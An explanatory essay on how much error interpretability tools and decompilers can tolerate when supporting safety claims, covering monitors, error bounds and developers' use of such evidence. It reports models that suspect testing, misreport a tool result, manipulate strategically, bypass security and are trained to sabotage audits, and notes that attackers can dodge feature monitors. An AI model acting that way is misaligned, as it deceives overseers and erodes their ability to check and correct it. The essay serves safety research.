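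The researchers did not find the same clean dependence on the starting year as in the earlier results. The top feature for "18" promotes large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 after a starting year of 90. Other features work only for a narrow range of starting years, and one affects the answer only when the year is 11. A feature that ranked 14th of 137 promotes small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. The researchers also found features for even numbers and multiples of five, which have no clear equivalent in the earlier results.

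Goodfire took its features from a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined results from many, which may explain part of the difference. A group of narrow features, each covering a few starting years, could together produce the same behaviour as one general neuron. But the transcoder may also divide up the computation differently from the network.

The comparison can't settle this because it uses calculated contributions, not interventions in GPT-2. A direct test would suppress the top feature on a prompt with a starting year of 90 and check whether 62 becomes less likely. The features in the write-up were also hand-picked for being clear or interesting, so they may make the transcoder look more successful than a random selection would.

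### A checklist for confirmation

These steps are for an intervention on a network, with the equivalent for a binary where there is one.

1. *State the prediction first.* Write down which features should change, which should stay the same, and what the new answer should be. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final digit of 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. An explanation based only on the first result would have seemed convincing.
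2. *Choose the layers in advance*, either from the graph or by using a separate set of prompts. If that isn't possible, run the same search for the control features.
3. *Include control features* that are about as active as the target and have decoder vectors of similar length, but little influence in the graph. If the target has a larger effect than all of 20 such controls, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%. For a binary, the control is an input that narrowly fails the condition and shouldn't trigger the behaviour.
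4. *Make the same change in the wrong place.* Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" active at the end of the first line of a poem, before the model wrote a second line ending in that word. Suppressing these and activating features for "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break, and not at other tokens.
5. *Test several strengths*, including zero, and report the weakest one that changes the answer. Compare the activations with the feature's range on ordinary text.
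6. *Look at the original's final output*, and not only at features that the graph says should change. Repeat the test with attention free to respond, since freezing it excludes some of the real effects.
7. *Report failures*, including prompts where the graph made no sense. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found planned words in about half of the poems. For a binary, the report should also list any changes made to get the program to run.

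### Why a confirmed mechanism may not be the only one

In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku used both the two-step route through Texas and a shortcut to the answer. The successful swap shows that the Texas step affects the answer.

Suppose the two-step route adds 3 to the score for "Austin", the shortcut adds 2, and the next most likely answer scores 1. Removing the Texas step leaves "Austin" ahead by 2 to 1, so someone who looked only at the top answer would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that step. If the other answer scored 2.5, removing the step would change the top answer, and the same person might wrongly conclude that there is no shortcut.

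When a researcher suppresses a feature, other parts of the network may also become active and compensate for its loss. Some mechanisms may operate only on different prompts, or through attention or whatever the error nodes represent. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" because each one shows that a mechanism operates in a certain context, but not how widely it applies or what else is happening.

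Even a confirmed effect can leave the meaning of a feature uncertain. Šekrst and Geld discuss experiments on whether a model believes it is being tested. A tool that describes internal states in English changed its descriptions as expected when the relevant state was strengthened or weakened. But they point out that the state could instead represent how artificial the prompt looks, and the interventions would then have the same effect.

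To show that a program can't do something, an analyst has to account for every way it could happen. An analyst in the study by Votipka and colleagues checked whether a program could read memory before anything had been written there. He examined all four paths through the function that was supposed to write the value. Two of them wrote it, and the other two returned −1, which made the program exit before the read. Running the program repeatedly in a debugger would have shown him only the paths it took in those runs. Nobody has a comparable list of paths for a large language model, and an attribution graph covers only part of the computation on a single prompt.

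## Deciding how much error a safety claim can tolerate

Suppose an analyst reads decompiled code and concludes that a certain message will crash the program. If the original program crashes when the analyst sends it that message, the decompiler's mistakes elsewhere don't matter. But if the analyst concludes that no message can crash the program, a decompiler mistake in one function could hide a message that does, and running the original once can't rule that out.

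The error rate a safety claim can tolerate depends on whether the claim is local (about one input or one behaviour) or universal (about everything a system might do), and on whether anyone can confirm it on the original. Even a poor reconstruction can lead to a sound local claim if the claim passes a test on the original. A universal claim usually can't be confirmed this way, so it needs either a proof or a good estimate of what the search would have missed.

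### Five kinds of claim

The table sorts claims about a network by the quantity that must be small for each claim to hold. The classification is an inference from the methods of both fields, not an established scheme.

| Claim | What has to be small | Evidence that would bound it |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism operates on this prompt | The chance that the observed effect has another cause | Interventions on the original, with controls |
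| It accounts for most of the behaviour | The share of the effect that the mechanism leaves unexplained | How much of the behaviour the mechanism can produce in the original by itself |
| A feature can serve as a monitor | The miss rate and the false-alarm rate | Labelled examples from the setting where the monitor will run |
| An explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs | The difference between the two models' outputs on those inputs | A random sample of those inputs, or a proof |
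| No dangerous mechanism exists | The chance that one exists and the search missed it | A proof for every input in range, or a search with a known detection rate |

For a claim about one prompt, a poor transcoder mostly wastes time. Suppose a researcher uses it to pick ten features to test, and only two have the predicted effect in the original model. The eight failures don't refute those two results, but the researcher has to account for having run ten tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the false-positive rate of each test to 0.5% keeps the overall risk at about 5%.

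A claim that a mechanism accounts for *most* of a behaviour also needs a limit on how much everything left out contributes. Suppose the original model scores one answer 4 points higher than another on some prompt. To test the claim, the researcher can find a similar prompt on which the model scores the two answers equally, then set the mechanism's features to the values they had on the first prompt. If the first answer now leads by 3 points, the mechanism accounts for about three-quarters of the lead.

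An attribution graph's replacement score can show early on that the graph has too much error to support a safety claim. In the "telephone" example, the graph from per-layer transcoders scored 0.37, so 63% of the influence on the output came from error nodes, which is too much for a claim about most of the computation.

### From KL divergence to differences in probability

A claim about new inputs has to rest on the full replacement model, since a local replacement model applies to only one prompt. If a tester has measured the KL divergence between the full replacement model and the original, Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on how much their probabilities can differ. Let $p$ and $q$ be the next-token probabilities of the original and the replacement on some prompt, and let $E$ be any set of tokens, such as all those that could begin a refusal. Then

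$$|p(E) - q(E)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)},$$

with the divergence in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

| KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.0004 | 1.4 |
| 0.0002 | 1 |

Real differences can come close to this limit. If the original gives $E$ a probability of 50% and the replacement gives it 71%, the divergence can be as low as 0.097 nats.

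A difference of a few percentage points can also matter a great deal when the event is rare. Suppose the original model begins a harmful answer 2% of the time and the replacement does so 0.01% of the time. The original does this 200 times as often, but if the two otherwise agree, the divergence is only 0.086 nats. A tester worried about a particular event should therefore measure its probability in both models directly. Pinsker's inequality is more useful when nobody knows in advance which event will matter.

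The calculation assumes that the tester measured the divergence on the prompt in question and over the whole vocabulary. An average divergence limits only the average difference, so the difference on a rare prompt can be much larger. Mao and colleagues reported an average divergence of 0.0004, which limits the average difference to 1.4 percentage points if the tokens outside the 100 they compared add little to the divergence.

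For a longer answer, the divergences add up. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the two models give to whole sequences of $T$ tokens, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\big],$$

where the expectation is over the text that the original writes before token $t$. At 0.1 nats per token, 20 tokens give 2 nats, and the limit becomes $\sqrt{2/2} = 1$, or 100 percentage points. Since no two probabilities can differ by more than that, the bound is empty. It doesn't show that the models behave differently, only that this measurement can't rule it out. Another result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, lowers the limit to 93 points, which is hardly more useful.

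To keep every difference over 20 tokens within 1 point, the divergence would have to average at most 0.00001 nats per token. This calculation holds even if errors on different tokens are correlated. But it assumes that the tester averaged the divergence over text that the original writes in the relevant setting, so a measurement on web pages can't simply replace one on chatbot answers.

### Errors along a path through a program

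Security analysts often trace how data from an attacker passes through several functions before it reaches a dangerous operation. Liu and colleagues found that 4.9% of decompiled functions that had passed their tests still behaved differently from the original on new inputs. If each function on a path of 20 had that chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 were right would be

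$$(1 - 0.049)^{20} \approx 0.37.$$

Independence is a strong assumption, because one decompiler bug can affect many similar functions. Without it, the chance that every function on the path is correct could be anywhere from 2%, if no two errors fell on the same path, to 95%, if the functions on a path were always all right or all wrong. The calculation also assumes that any error would invalidate the analyst's conclusion, though many won't affect the data being traced. It could also be too optimistic, because the 4.9% error rate is a minimum and the functions in those tests may be easier to decompile than the ones on a real path.

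At the 1.2% error rate that D-Helix measured for Ghidra, the same formula gives a chance of just under 80% that the path is error-free. Raising that chance to 95% would require an error rate of about 0.26% per function.

None of these figures matters much if the analyst can construct an input and watch the original binary follow the path. The 37% then affects how often the analyst's leads fail, but a confirmed lead is still real. Showing that no such path exists is harder, because any incorrectly reconstructed function could hide one. A program of 1,000 functions would have about 49 of these at an error rate of 4.9% and about 12 at 1.2%.

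### Static analysis on decompiled code

A static analyser searches source code for likely vulnerabilities without running it. *The Convergence of Source Code and Binary Vulnerability Discovery* (Mantovani, Compagna and colleagues, 2022) tested how well this works on decompiled code, using eight analysers and nine real applications with ten known vulnerabilities. It compared the analysers' warnings for the original source with those for the output of the decompilers Hex-Rays, Ghidra and RetDec.

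The analysers made 42 correct detections on the source code, counting a vulnerability once for each analyser that found it. They made 30 on the decompiled code, or 71% as many. But two of those 30 were new, so only 28 of the original 42 detections were made again.

| Type of vulnerability | Detections in the source | Still detected after decompilation | New detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow (five cases) | 21 | 18 | 0 |
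| Integer overflow | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Null pointer use | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Use of memory after freeing it | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Division by zero | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Freeing memory twice | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The losses depend heavily on the type of bug. Division by zero involved two ordinary integers, which the decompilers reproduced well. The analysers were much worse at finding the integer overflow and the use of freed memory. The two new detections occurred because a compiler optimisation had merged several functions into one, which made a bug that spanned functions easier to find.

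Analysers sometimes did better on code that is harder for people to read. Two analysers found the null pointer bug only in RetDec's output, where the fields of a record appeared as separate variables. Mantovani and colleagues had judged this output the least readable of the three.

False alarms rose by 232% on average, but the increase varied widely between tools. On Hex-Rays output, the analyser Infer went from 718 false alarms to 3,630, while Clang's analyser went from 1,021 to 1,031. Fewer false alarms didn't always mean better analysis. Some disappeared because the analysers could no longer track freed memory, which also made them miss real bugs.

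Mantovani and colleagues measured the 71% on vulnerabilities that at least two analysers could find in the source, so it doesn't estimate how many an analyst would find in an arbitrary binary. They also wrote custom search rules for two of the analysers, and counted a vulnerability as detected if it was found in the output of any of the three decompilers. Five analysers needed code that compiles, and repairing the decompiled code by hand took between 90 minutes and eight hours per application. A day's work on each of the two largest applications wasn't enough, so they inserted repaired versions of the relevant functions into the original source.

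Each of the ten vulnerabilities was still found in the decompiled code by at least one of the eight analysers, so an analyst with plenty of time could find them all by running every analyser and checking each warning against the binary. A warning points to a specific place in the code, so a false one wastes time but needn't lead to a wrong conclusion. When an analyser gives no warning, the analyst has nothing specific to check. The absence of a warning doesn't prove that even source code is safe, and on decompiled code about a third of the detections were missing.

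### Using a feature as a monitor

A monitor checks whether a feature is active while the original network runs. The network's output never passes through the transcoder, so high reconstruction error may do no harm, as long as the feature responds at the right times. Olah makes a similar distinction, writing that "much can be forgiven" when features only model what a network represents. Features that model its computation can mislead a researcher even if each is easy to interpret.

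A safety claim about a monitor should bound its miss rate and false-alarm rate. Suppose a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 1,000, and a monitor catches 95% of those cases and gives a false alarm on 1% of transcripts without it. In a million transcripts, it catches 950 cases, misses 50 and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms are real. That may be acceptable if someone reviews each alarm, but not if each alarm automatically blocks a user.

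Anthropic describes a monitor of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which reports the model's capabilities and safety tests. During training, the company tracked sparse-autoencoder features related to evaluation awareness, deception and distress, and used another Claude model to filter the flagged transcripts. One class of features, related to the model suspecting a test, was active for genuine reasons in about one in 1,000 transcripts. The features can therefore find real cases, but this figure doesn't measure how many they missed.

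Measuring the miss rate takes many examples. By the $3/n$ rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% requires about 300 real cases, and the monitor must catch all of them. If one transcript in 1,000 contains the behaviour, a random search would have to cover about 300,000 transcripts to find that many. Using the monitor to collect the cases would take less work, but would leave out the ones it misses.

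The choice of threshold doesn't solve this problem. A percentile threshold, for example, controls how many transcripts people have to read, but not how many real cases fall below it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, reports that a monitor flagging transcripts with feature activations at the 99th percentile found episodes of strategic manipulation and bypassed security during training.

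False alarms and misses also distort estimates of how common a behaviour is. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article, interpretability tools indicated that Mythos Preview privately suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. If the tools had a hit rate of $h$ and a false-alarm rate of $f$, the true share would be

$$\frac{0.29 - f}{h - f}.$$

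With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, it would be 24%. With rates of 80% and 20%, it would be 15%.

Anthropic's measure of private suspicion in Opus 4.6 is especially sensitive to false alarms. The researchers used a model to describe in words the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted the transcript if even one description suggested that Opus 4.6 knew it was in an evaluation. If each description had a 1% chance of wrongly suggesting this, and the errors were independent, 39% of transcripts would count by chance. A comparison between two conditions is more reliable than the absolute rate, because false alarms would probably affect both conditions.

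Monitors can also fail undetected. Barez and colleagues point out that a feature may stop tracking its concept on unfamiliar inputs, and that attackers who know which features a developer monitors could design prompts that avoid activating them. So the labelled examples should include attempts at evasion.

Detecting a problem is also easier than correcting it. In experiments on clinical errors, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found that probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) could detect the relevant knowledge almost perfectly. But the best of four methods for correcting the model's answers with such knowledge gave no net improvement at standard strength, and even at high strength it fixed fewer than a quarter of the missed errors. A developer who plans to intervene when a monitor raises an alarm therefore has to test the intervention separately.

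### How developers have used interpretability evidence

The Opus 4.6 system card contains a good example of a local claim. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was misleading the user on purpose.

Anthropic made an attribution graph using crosscoders, which are related to cross-layer transcoders. The graph showed two competing mechanisms. One attended to the tool's answer and promoted 492, while a stronger one attended to an answer the model had worked out while reading the question. Anthropic concluded that the false report came from this earlier calculation and not from an intention to deceive. But other evidence, including deception features that became active after the model had written 491, suggested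 that the model then recognised its report as misleading.

The graph suggests an explanation that readers might not have found from the transcript alone, but the case study doesn't describe an intervention to test it. The researchers could have suppressed the features for the earlier answer and checked whether the model reported 492. Even a successful test would support the explanation only for this transcript, because other false reports about tools might have different causes.

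Anthropic also compares which features are most active at different stages of training. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the comparison showed a large increase in features related to evaluation awareness, which further tests could check. For Opus 4.6, the researchers inspected the features that had changed most and found no particularly concerning patterns. This is weaker evidence about safety because it covers only the features they inspected.

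A more demanding use was to estimate how much detecting a possible test had changed the model's results on safety tests. The researchers recorded activations on pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and another describing an ordinary conversation, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction associated with testing. They then suppressed several such directions in the original model and, as a control, suppressed unrelated directions.

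Suppressing one of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero in three tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. From this and other evidence, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse if it were much less aware of being tested.

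This experiment changed the original model's activations directly, so transcoder error can't have affected the result. Its main weakness is that, by Anthropic's measure, unspoken suspicion of being tested remained fairly common after the intervention. Removing it completely might have had a larger effect.

In a separate sabotage risk report, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 does not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to later catastrophes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and listed four general claims in Anthropic's case. One is that the alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals. Anthropic bases that claim on interpretability, simulated scenarios, monitoring of trial use and testing by outside groups.

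So the argument relies partly on interpretability. In a passage quoted by the financial news site Upstox, Anthropic calls its use of interpretability tools "complementary". METR, which saw an unredacted version of the report, judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

Whole reports also differ in how much depends on them. Anthropic (2025) described its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 as "not currently load-bearing" under its safety policy, because the model hadn't reached the capability threshold at which the policy would require one. An error in that pilot would have affected the company's decisions less than the same error in a report that a release depended on.

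### What a clean search is worth

In its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic made the much broader claim that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", as quoted by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The argument for this claim depends on whether the assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model.

That detection rate is the quantity to bound for a universal claim. If $\pi$ is the probability of a dangerous mechanism before the search and $d$ is the chance that the search would find it, the probability after a clean search is

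$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}.$$

This assumes that a safe model always gets a clean result. For a starting probability of 5%, the results are:

| Detection rate | Probability after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.3% |

The 30% row matches a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, in which researchers find no deception circuit but have examined only 30% of a model's computation. If the circuit were equally likely to be anywhere and the researchers never missed one in the part they examined, $d$ would be 30%. A clean result would then lower the probability only from 5% to 3.6%. Nobody knows how to measure coverage this precisely.

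Auditors can estimate their detection rate by searching models in which someone else has planted a dangerous behaviour. Anthropic reports that its automated audit, with a human reviewer, identified models that the company had trained to sabotage it. If auditors found the planted behaviour in ten models out of ten, a 95% lower bound on their detection rate would be 74%. This bound applies only to similar cases, and a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training, particularly one that the model tries to hide.

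Some evidence suggests that a broad search can miss important problems. According to *Section 4a*, another third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic spent 24 hours assessing the model before employees could use it in agentic tools. A group that included interpretability researchers ran about 12 parallel investigations. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared later during monitored internal use. The model could have had those behaviours without having misaligned goals, so this doesn't refute the conclusion about goals, but it suggests caution about how much a clean result rules out.

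According to the post from Redwood Research, current assessments aren't critical because models like Mythos Preview seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe to begin with. This corresponds to a low $\pi$ in the formula. If the starting probability is 0.1%, even a detection rate of 50% leaves only 0.05%. But most of the reassurance then comes from the starting estimate rather than the search. The detection rate matters more if people are less confident at the start that a model is safe.

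### How far to trust the explanations

Olah writes that one of the deepest hopes for this research is "explanations we can really deeply trust". Low error on familiar text doesn't justify that trust if the transcoder uses a different mechanism from the original model. Olah regards faithfulness as a matter of degree and sees promising ways to improve it. A faithful enough explanation could help an auditor predict what a model would do in untested situations.

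Even for much simpler networks, a final explanation can be hard to reach. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks that learned a mathematical task, group operations. One group of researchers proposed an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023. A second group argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third group found both incomplete and offered a broader account that includes them. The earlier explanations had some value, but it would have been a mistake to treat either as complete.

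Barez and colleagues recommend using interpretability as one layer of protection among several. They warn that finding no deception circuit in a replacement model doesn't rule one out in the original. An imperfect layer can still be valuable. Suppose interpretability and behavioural tests each missed 20% of dangerous models. Together they would miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same models.

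How much interpretability adds therefore depends on whether it catches problems that behavioural tests miss, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the tool example, interpretability gave the researchers a new explanation for something a behavioural audit had already found. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which current interpretability tools gave automated auditors no clear advantage.

Ladner and Althoff want formal guarantees, because tests on ordinary text are weak evidence about inputs chosen to cause a failure. They also argue that correcting a replacement model separately for each input partly defeats the purpose of recovering the network's mechanism. Their proofs of δ-equivalence give such a guarantee for single layers, but the verifiers don't yet scale to a full language model. Demanding a formal guarantee for every claim would also rule out useful local findings that researchers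 can already test on the original network.

These positions conflict less if each applies to a different kind of claim. A partial explanation can be enough to find a mechanism on one prompt, and a monitor can be useful without explaining the whole model. Demanding deep trust or a formal guarantee is most reasonable when someone wants to rely on an explanation for untested inputs or claim that a danger is absent.

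Researchers can also narrow a claim to fit the evidence. Barez and colleagues suggest replacing "no deception circuit exists" with, for example, a statement that the search found none among the 10% of nodes and edges with the highest attribution scores. A claim about unknown propensities could state which behaviours the auditors searched for, which inputs and parts of the model they covered, and how many planted examples they found.
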